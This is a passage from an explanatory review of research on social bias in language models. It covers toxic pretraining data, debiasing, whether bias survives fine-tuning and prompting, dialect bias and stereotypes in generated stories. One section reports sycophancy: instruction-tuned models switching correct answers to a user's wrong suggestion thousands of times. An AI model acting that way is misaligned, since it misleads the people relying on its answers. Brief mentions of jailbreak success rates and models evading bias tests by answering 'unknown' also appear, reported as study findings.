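| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The base model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic than the clean model after both received the same treatment, whichever treatment was used. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than separate directions to store them in, so rare concepts overlap with others. Seeing more examples of toxicity should give the model a more distinct direction for it, which developers can then suppress with less damage to everything else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read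 the models' internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in a model trained with 4chan text.

The benefit varies a lot. For fine-tuning, it was only about two points on each test. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, raising its loss on ordinary web text to 3.23, compared with 2.88.

A fairer comparison pairs medium steering for the 4chan model with strong steering for the clean one, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit under steering also shrank when 4chan text exceeded 10% of the data.

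Li and colleagues also tested how well the models resisted prompts designed to break their safeguards. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, the 7.5-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into text that explained the harm. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and marked harmful passages with a tag that the model could learn to avoid. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full method reduced the success rate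 of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused some harmless requests. This comparison doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods with filtering alone. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text, and for the others they added the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests, and the models given the new material after 20% or 60% were the safest.

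Filtering alone also seems to have reduced the model's knowledge. It answered 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the model trained with the new material from the start answered 12.7%. Their averages over seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

This is evidence against deleting harmful text and doing nothing else, but not for keeping it unchanged. The model trained only on safe text was also not given the examples of refusal, which may be why it did badly.

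Whether filtering helps therefore depends partly on what happens to the model afterwards. Li and colleagues' results favour filtering if people will use the base model directly, but keeping some toxic text may help if the developer will adapt the model with preference training or steering. The evidence on representational bias is thinner, because toxicity scores miss polite stereotypes and don't show which groups are absent. Of these experiments on toxic text, only the BabyLM study measured stereotypes, and it didn't test whether later adaptation would have reversed the result.

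### From small models to frontier models

The pronoun experiments support the conclusion that reducing the stereotypical pairing of gender and occupation in the training data, or balancing gendered terms more generally, reduces measured bias. This happened in Pythia, OLMo 2 and the BabyLM, which differ in size, data and the stage of training that researchers altered. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, also start by learning to predict text, so it would be surprising if these associations had no effect on them. Finding a skew in a frontier model's corpus is therefore a good reason to test the model for it.

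The effect grew with model size in Pythia, but in OLMo 2 the smaller model changed more than the larger one. The OLMo 2 comparison isn't a clean test of size, because the researchers retrained the 1B model for 500 steps and the 7B model for only 150, at different points in training. These conflicting results don't establish a reliable trend that would extend to a model many times larger.

The amount of altered text matters too. The 21 billion tokens that made up 7% of Pythia's training would be 0.14% of the roughly 15 trillion used for Llama 3, a large model from 2024. A frontier developer who altered the same number of tokens might see a much smaller effect.

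Experiments that change the data late in pretraining may also overstate the effect the same text would have if it were spread through the whole corpus. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that changing at most the last 500 million tokens of pretraining affected how models behaved after further training. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety-related text produced most of the effect. In one of the study's tests, 196 of the 1,000 prompts overlapped with this text and were excluded from the results. Any experiment that adds text needs the same check, because a model trained on the test prompts can score well without having changed in general.

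A developer who needs to know how large the effect is has to measure it on models like its own. It could start from late checkpoints of models of two or more sizes, alter different proportions of the relevant text, and include control runs that randomly edit the same amount of text. It would also have to test the models after adaptation, since all three pronoun experiments measured bias before adaptation.

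## Experiments on whether bias survives fine-tuning and prompting

The pronoun experiments tested base models, but most people use adapted ones, so it matters whether bias survives adaptation. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the claim that social biases a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a particular task after fine-tuning. Later researchers have extended the term to prompting.

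Suppose an employer fine-tunes a model on its past hiring decisions, and the resulting tool ranks women's CVs too low. The model may have learned this bias from its pretraining data, from the employer's decisions, or from both. Finding the same bias in the base model wouldn't show which source caused it, because similar prejudices shape web text and hiring records. A better test is to change the bias of the base model, fine-tune it as before, and see whether the tool's rankings change.

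Whether bias transfers from a pretrained model to its adapted versions affects who should reduce it. If it does transfer, upstream mitigation (reducing bias before adaptation) would help everyone who builds on the model. If it doesn't, every developer needs downstream mitigation, which reduces bias during or after adaptation to one task.

### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning it

The most encouraging early results came from Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the pretrained RoBERTa model on one task with a method that reduces bias, discarded the final layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task without such a method. If the second classifier was less biased than usual, the reduction in bias had carried over.

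For hate speech, they used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured how much a classifier's false alarm rate on sentences about each group differed from its overall rate, so lower scores are better.

| First task → second task | No first task | Ordinary first task | Debiased first task | Debiasing on the second task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
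| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both tasks used Gab posts, debiasing the first task clearly helped. When the tasks used different sites, most of the improvement came from having a first task at all. An ordinary first task accounts for 6.0 of the 7.8 points gained on Gab and 3.3 of the 4.7 gained on Stormfront. Debiasing the first task accounts for the other 1.8 and 1.4 points, which are small compared with the variation between runs. Debiasing the second task directly worked much better in every case.

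The other tasks gave mixed results. A toxicity classifier correctly passed 81.2% of tweets in African-American English after a debiased first task, up from 78.8% without a first task. Debiasing the second task directly didn't help. When models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without a first task, 10.5 after an ordinary one and 9.3 after a debiased one. Debiasing the first task therefore reduced the harm it did, but the gap was still larger than with no first task.

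Steed and colleagues came closer to testing pretraining itself. They also used RoBERTa, on two tasks:

- Predicting a person's occupation from an online biography, with pronouns removed. The dataset had over 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. The measure of bias was how often the classifier recognised, say, surgeons whose biographies had used "she", divided by the same rate for "he".
- Judging whether comments by Wikipedia editors were toxic. The dataset had almost 130,000 comments, and the researchers looked at errors on comments with any of 50 identity terms.

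Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's word vectors, debiased the vectors by removing a gender direction, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. None of these changes made much difference in the occupation task. The model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps between occupations as the ordinary one, with a correlation of 0.93. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay".

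In unaltered models, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues used regression to explain this. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates, while a large fall in the model's bias before fine-tuning was associated with a change of only 0.5%. They concluded that the fine-tuning data explain the disparities better than pretraining does.

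But equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the gaps. So although the share of women predicts the gaps well, it can't be their direct cause. It is probably a proxy for differences in how people write about men and women in the same job, which remain when the numbers are equal.

### When either source is enough

The toxicity task shows why changing one stage can have so little effect. Steed and colleagues removed every fine-tuning comment that contained an identity term, then fine-tuned models with and without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between each model's biases and the original pattern.

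| Fine-tuning data | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | (original pattern) | 0.64 |
| No comments with identity terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when the model could learn it from neither the pretraining data nor the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model judged the word "gay" on its own to be toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect it had learned this from hostile uses of the word on the web. A model without pretraining could learn the same bias from a small number of comments in the fine-tuning data.

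This supports the hypothesis more than the paper's title suggests. Pretraining was enough to produce the bias when the fine-tuning data said nothing about a group. When the fine-tuning data were also biased, removing the bias from pretraining still left the bias in those data. The comparison is imperfect because the model without pretraining was right only 67% of the time on the full data, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. But it suggests that a developer who fixes only one stage may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the stage was harmless.

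### Weak links between measures

Other researchers compared intrinsic and extrinsic scores without changing the model. Steed and colleagues cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who found no reliable correlation between the two in static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. They attributed this partly to some intrinsic measures being unsuitable for the purpose.

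Cao and colleagues (2022) found weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in newer models too. According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), Cao's team measured intrinsic bias by comparing the probabilities of more and less stereotypical sentences, and extrinsic bias by running a stereotype classifier on text the model had written from different prompts. Because these tests differ so much, a weak correlation is little evidence that bias failed to transfer.

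### Prompting the same model

Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure before and after adaptation. They studied prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, they calculated how often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, minus how often it did so when the pronoun was female. They first determined the model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to continuations of a plain sentence, then posed the same question as multiple choice, with or without worked examples.

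Across occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model. But a correlation can stay high while the bias shrinks. The table gives the average size of the bias, in percentage points, for two of the models. In the ambiguous sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person.

| Model and sentences | Plain sentence | Question | Question with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
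| Llama 3 8B, ambiguous | 46.0 | 48.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, unambiguous | 27.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, ambiguous | 38.4 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, unambiguous | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Prompting the smaller model (8B) with a question removed about three quarters of its bias on unambiguous sentences, although the overall correlation was 0.98. The question apparently helped the model find the answer when the grammar gave one, but the model relied on stereotypes as much as before on ambiguous sentences.

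The correlation of 0.94 is also easier to reach than it sounds. WinoBias has 20 occupations with a male majority and 20 with a female majority. Suppose a model's bias averaged +40 points in one group and −40 in the other, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each. The correlation would be 0.88 even if the order within each group were random. So the 0.94 mostly shows that occupations kept the same gender association.

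The results for other groups need even more care. On BBQ-lite, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the correlation between one model's bias before and after prompting was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, calculated across the groups in each category and five repeated runs. Age had only two groups, old and not old, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the 0.98 shows little more than that the same group fared worse before and after prompting. Religion had more groups, so its lower figure is arguably more informative. Nationality and sexual orientation had the weakest correlations, at 0.42 and 0.47 without worked examples.

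Sivakumar and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by prompting. Asking the 8B model to explain the stereotypes in a question before answering raised its average bias slightly, from 27.8 to 29.0. A method that first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders lowered it to 5.7, but left Mistral 7B at 16.4. Telling the 8B model that everyone in each occupation was of the less expected gender lowered its bias to 18.1 and reversed many of its preferences. In the 70B model, which was less biased to begin with, the same statement overcorrected and raised the bias from 9.9 to 29.0.

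### CLIP models joined to a language model

Adaptation can also mean joining a pretrained model to another one. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model, so that the combined model could answer questions about images and write captions. They kept the weights of both models fixed and trained only a small network between them. They then compared bias before and after the models were joined, using several measures for gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

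None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and if there were no link, a result at least that strong would arise by chance 6% of the time. These results are weak evidence that there is no link, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual threshold. The study would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.5.

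Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to convergence. All ten connecting networks had to produce output that the same language model could use, so training pushed them towards similar representations. The average similarity between models, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it. Ramos and colleagues conclude that bias from pretraining becomes largely irrelevant.

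That conclusion goes too far. Ten models can converge on the same biased behaviour, and then comparing them would not reveal its source. All ten systems also shared a language model with biases of its own. The similarity score compares lists of how alike each pair of images is, so it would also approach 1 if the connecting networks made all images look alike, even if the finer differences between images varied from one network to another.

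The study also shows how much a bias score depends on the test images. Among 29 CLIP models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full set of images had the highest bias on images with guitars. A single bias score may therefore poorly predict how a CLIP model behaves on a task with different images.

### Correlations within a model and across models

Sivakumar and colleagues calculated correlations across occupations within each model, while Ramos and colleagues calculated them across models. The two methods can produce different results from the same data. In this invented example, positive numbers mean that a model associates the job with men, and each pair shows the bias before and after adaptation.

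| Model | Mechanic | Clerk | Nurse | Average size before | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +15 → +30 | 0 → 0 | −15 → −30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | +30 → +15 | 0 → 0 | −30 → −15 | 20 | 10 |
| C | +45 → +30 | 0 → 0 | −45 → −30 | 30 | 20 |

Within each model, the correlation across jobs is exactly 1, because the jobs keep their order and spacing. Across models, the correlation between the average sizes is 0. Bias would therefore appear to transfer perfectly if we looked only at jobs, and not at all if we looked only at models. If adaptation instead reversed every sign, the average sizes wouldn't change, so the correlation across models would be 1, while the correlation within each model would be −1.

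A tester who wants to know which groups an adapted model is likely to treat badly needs the correlation within the model, while a developer choosing the least biased of several base models needs the correlation across models. Neither correlation shows what would happen if the developer reduced a base model's bias, which would require an intervention like those of Jin and Steed.

### How far the results fit together

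Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Bias seems to transfer most strongly when adaptation changes the model least. Prompting changes no weights, so Sivakumar and colleagues in effect measured the same model twice with the same sentences, and one would expect a high correlation. Ramos and colleagues cite work by Ghate and colleagues (2025) in which CLIP's biases affected image searches that used its representations unaltered.

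Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, at least where the new data cover the same subjects. Ramos and colleagues also cite Wang and Russakovsky (2023), who found that pretraining bias affected image classifiers only if the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. This is consistent with the toxicity experiment, where pretraining mattered most when the fine-tuning data no longer contained mentions of the groups.

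Ramos and colleagues, however, left every weight in CLIP unchanged and still found no consistent link between its bias and bias in the final output. They trained the connecting network on 558,000 captioned images and further question-and-answer data, which gave it plenty of opportunity to change what it received from CLIP. The amount of new training between the pretrained model and the final output may be a better guide than whether the original weights changed.

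The choice of measure explains some of the remaining disagreement, but nobody has varied all these factors separately. A decisive study would take several base models, change their biases by known amounts, adapt each by both prompting and fine-tuning, and use the same measure throughout.

### Upstream mitigation in newer models

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced gender bias in three open language models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3), then used the models to make predictions about credit, employment and income.

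Their method starts from questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives "women" 0.7 and "men" 0.3, the gap is 0.4. Further training then minimises

L = −λ₁L(unlearn) + λ₂L(learn) + λ₃L(gap) + λ₄L(norm),

where the λs are positive weights. The first term makes the stereotypical answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. On their own, these two could push the model into the opposite stereotype, so the third penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities. The fourth keeps the model's behaviour on neutral text close to what it was.

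Intrinsic bias fell, and the later predictions became fairer in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy. Adding downstream mitigation improved fairness further. This contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Steed and colleagues, that upstream mitigation is mostly futile. One likely reason is that the questions, like the later tasks, were about money and work, so the method changed associations that could affect the predictions. The results are weaker evidence on whether general debiasing would help with a task that nobody had anticipated.

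In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a set of weight changes that reduced stereotypes in base versions of Llama and Mistral, then added the same changes to the instruction-tuned versions. Bias fell there too, with little loss of language ability. They infer that developers need to debias only the base model, because models fine-tuned from it will also be essentially unbiased. The result shows that the base and tuned models store stereotypes in similar ways. But because the researchers added the changes after instruction tuning, it doesn't show that a debiased model would stay that way through fine-tuning on biased data.

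### What instruction and preference training change

Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on the plain WinoBias sentences. Instruction tuning lowered the average bias of Mistral 7B from 40.9 to 34.1 points and that of Falcon 40B from 30.9 to 29.5. The correlations between the base and tuned versions' bias across occupations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, so the pattern of stereotypes barely changed.

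In OLMo, by contrast, adaptation greatly increased the share of women in the model's writing about occupations. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A request to describe an engineer clearly leaves the engineer's gender open, and developers may have trained the model to choose a woman in such cases. Gender is less obviously at issue when the model has to work out whether "she" refers to an engineer or a secretary in a sentence that mentions both.

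This points to a difference between overt bias, which appears when a prompt names the group, and covert bias, which appears when the prompt only hints at it. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with a method from sociology. They gave human participants and 11 language models short descriptions of fictional people, with details such as gender, religion and employment varied at random, and asked for a rating. Because the details vary independently, a regression can estimate how much each one changes the rating.

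Such descriptions help hide the study's purpose from human participants, so they have less reason to give answers that make them look good. German participants rated how close they could imagine being to each person, on a seven-point scale from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". They rated Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries lower. Some models did the opposite and rated people from Syria above people from Poland. Models also rated men up to 0.26 points below women, but gender made no significant difference to the human ratings.

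These effects were particularly strong in instruction-tuned models and for gender and race, which bias tests cover most often. Yet bias against marginalised groups persisted in less explicit tests of the same models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that naming a group triggers the socially desirable behaviour that models learn after pretraining. The comparison with base models is less precise because those models often failed to give a usable rating.

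Weeber and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that additional preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias, and Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found little open racial prejudice but substantial bias against speakers of African American English. In hiring tests by Wang and colleagues (2026), instruction-tuned models favoured women and Black applicants but put applicants with disabilities at a disadvantage, and both effects were much weaker in base models. Adaptation therefore changed which groups were disadvantaged rather than simply reducing bias.

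A plausible explanation is that people who write example answers or rate a model's replies can correct only the bias they notice. Raters can easily mark down a reply that insults a named group, but a slightly worse reply to someone whose name or dialect suggests that group looks harmless unless they can compare it with the reply someone else received. Whatever the cause, a test that names groups openly will tend to overstate how much adaptation has helped.

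### Biases that arise after pretraining

Some biases hardly exist in base models. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this and related weaknesses by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a remark such as "I think the answer is C", an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or a fake earlier answer from the model itself. They counted a flip when the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong answer with it.

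| Model family | Flips in base model | Flips in instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Raw counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a model can flip only on questions it gets right without the cue. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report the flip rate among only those questions. It was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after fine-tuning on example answers, the first step after pretraining, which is still about an elevenfold increase.

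Base models could register the cues without acting on them. To check, the researchers used a base model's internal activity to predict which questions would make its tuned version change its answer. In the four families other than Qwen, adding the cue improved the predictions only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the improvement came from the user's explicit suggestions.

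Qwen is the exception, but it may still support the main finding. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so behavior those models learned in post-training may have entered the base model through the data. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this explanation.

Instruction tuning slightly reduced Mistral 7B's gender stereotypes in the WinoBias sentences but raised its sycophantic flips from 95 to about 5,630. A developer who audited the pretraining corpus could have anticipated the stereotypes but probably not the sycophancy, which seems to come mainly from the later training.

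Both patterns can also appear in one kind of behaviour. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* used 4,442 questions to examine arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. The study asked each question directly 30 times, and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. It called a repeated answer a deep bias if it survived the rewording and a shallow bias if it didn't. The table shows the share of questions with each kind of bias at successive stages of Olmo 3's training.

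| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep biases mostly came from pretraining, while shallow ones grew nearly fivefold afterwards. After fine-tuning on example answers, the most stable biases matched the base model's top answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the least stable. If social stereotypes behave the same way, a tester could reword a prompt to get a rough idea of whether a bias comes from pretraining. But choosing a butterfly is a very different task from judging a job applicant, and no one has shown that stereotypes do behave this way.

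The paper also concludes that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Further fine-tuning on varied answers reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but the relative reductions were almost the same, at 42% and 41%. Relative reductions differed only for a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which reduced deep biases by about 15% and shallow ones by about 23%.

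## Tests of deployed systems and what they show about harm

Most companies don't publish the training data or base models behind their products, but outsiders can test a product by sending it requests and studying its replies. Researchers have found skewed output in many systems this way. They have much less evidence that the skew came from pretraining data or left anyone worse off.

### Matched and open requests

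In a matched-request test, researchers send a system pairs of requests that differ only in a cue to identity, such as an applicant's name, and compare the replies. Economists use the same design to test employers for discrimination, by sending them similar CVs under different names. If s(x, a) is the score that request x receives with cue a, the average effect of the cue over N requests is

D = (1/N) Σ [s(xᵢ, a) − s(xᵢ, b)].

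Opposite effects can cancel out in D, as they can in an average change in women's share, so some researchers also average the absolute differences. But this average can be above zero without any bias, because many systems give varying answers to the same request. Testers have to repeat identical requests to find out how much of it is due to chance.

A cue can also carry more information than the tester intended. For example, a name may suggest a person's age or class as well as their gender. A difference between replies isn't always a fault, either. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) asked three language models for messages promoting causes such as clean energy to audiences of different ages, genders and regions. The messages for younger people emphasised competence and energy, while those for older people emphasised warmth and tradition. Targeted messages are meant to suit their audience,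 so the researcher still has to decide which differences are unjustified.

In a test with open requests, researchers leave some or all of a person's identity unstated, ask for many outputs, and count who appears in them. These requests are closer to how people use chatbots, but the counts mean little without a baseline, such as what human writers produce.

### Animals in children's stories

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal of unstated gender says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. They collected 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal, then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the main character. They compared the models' stories with 1,327 continuations of the river version written by people, mostly recruited through *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet.

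The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out characters without a gender.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
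| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |

On average, only 2.2% of the models' characters were feminine. Changing the setting or the temperature made little difference. Finkley and colleagues argue that developers who rely on neutral language to avoid bias may erase women instead.

The table supports only part of that argument. Olmo 3 was the most neutral model, but it divided its gendered characters almost as people did. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and made nearly all of its gendered characters male. In the river stories, the only ones that match the human sample, the models gave 34.4% of characters a gender and made 2.8% of all characters feminine. If they had divided their gendered characters as people did, 8.7% of all characters would have been feminine. So neutrality accounts for the fall from the human figure of 13.4% to 8.7%, and a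 stronger preference for male characters accounts for the further fall to 2.8%.

### Stereotypes in ten languages

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one attribute of the main character, such as a high income. The models filled in the rest. Other language models then extracted the character's remaining attributes, and the researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often. They measured this with lift, which is how often an attribute appears when the prompt specifies another one, divided by how often it appears overall. This is pointwise mutual information (PMI) without the logarithm. They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. A pair can have a high lift and still be rare. If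 2% of all characters and 5% of high-income characters were Jewish, the lift would be 2.5, although 95% of high-income characters weren't Jewish.

In the UK, 247 people rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, alongside roughly 200 harmless ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models did no better. Telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

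About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages tested. In English, for example, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that tests in a single language can badly underestimate bias. They are probably right, but the one-half figure may exaggerate how local the stereotypes are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so a stereotype present in all ten languages could easily reach statistical significance in just one or two.

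Models look much less biased on multiple-choice tests. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ, which asks questions about people from two social groups and offers "unknown" as one of the answers. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found that two Qwen3 models gave a wrong answer that matched a stereotype only 0.72% of the time.

A model can look fair on such tests by avoiding an answer. When Ramineni and colleagues told the larger Qwen3 model to rely on the text and watch for bias, its error rate fell from 1.30% to 0.16% on questions the text didn't answer. But its error rate rose from 11.06% to 29.15% on questions the text did answer, mostly because the model still chose "unknown".

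### Dialect

The best-known matched-request study is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. One of their two datasets contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English (e.g. "I be so happy" and "I am so happy"). They put each text into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, gave to adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent".

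The adjectives the models most associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in surveys since 1933. When asked explicitly about African Americans, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 22.8% when the defendant used standard English.

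Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with added errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard text couldn't account for the results. Because no court would decide a case from a single tweet, the trials are a less convincing guide to real decisions.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) later used the same 2,019 pairs to test somewhat newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4). Each model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The paper reports Cohen's d, here the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

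When the models received one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version better on nearly every trait. The effects were largest for traits such as articulation (0.59 to 0.69) and smallest for determination (below 0.2). When the models received both versions together, the differences grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This increase matters for tools that rank applicants against each other, though it was not consistent across the other versions of Llama tested.

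The large effects on articulation and sophistication partly reflect how standard the English is, which is what differs between the tweets. Lower ratings for intelligence and politeness are better evidence of prejudice, because the two versions mean the same thing. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, while Hofmann and colleagues found that naming the racial group made the associations more positive. Both results may be correct, because a developer could train a model to speak well of African Americans without changing how it rates their dialect.

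These results come from models that are no longer the newest, and both studies used the same set of tweets. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes an extension to Nigerian varieties of English and to housing decisions. A language model generated its Nigerian sentences. Two native speakers checked them, but the sentences may still differ slightly from how people write the dialect.

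### Extra reasoning on tasks that go against stereotypes

Psychologists measure implicit bias in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they sort words under different rules. Most people are faster when the rule fits a stereotype, such as grouping men with careers, than when it goes against one. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the test for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They told each model, for example, always to place men under "family" and women under "career", then asked where "Steve" belonged. They counted the tokens in the model's reasoning instead of measuring reaction time.

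OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of ten tests, with effect sizes (d) from 0.53 to 1.26. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects, from 0.12 to 0.72, which were significant in eight tests. On most of the tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype.

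The models also differed in which tasks they refused, and nearly all refusals came in the tests about race. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals were of tasks that went against a stereotype, while 84% of Claude's were of tasks that fitted one. Claude's reasoning often mentioned the Implicit Association Test, so it may behave differently on ordinary requests.

Longer reasoning isn't itself a harm, and the rule already determined the correct answer. All five models also used more tokens when they had to group flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The method therefore detects learned associations of any kind and gives little evidence about whether a model will treat someone unfairly.

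*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures bias in models' answers with a test in which a model assigns words to one of two groups. The score is the share of stereotypical choices for one set of words, plus the share for the other set, minus 1. A model that gave 90% of career words to men and 80% of family words to women would score 0.7, and a model with no preference would score 0. Letting models reason first lowered the bias in some cases but not in others. Ramineni and colleagues found that models were most likely to give a stereotyped answer when they repeatedly second-guessed themselves while reasoning. Hard questions may cause both the second-guessing and the stereotyped answers.

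### Résumés and hiring

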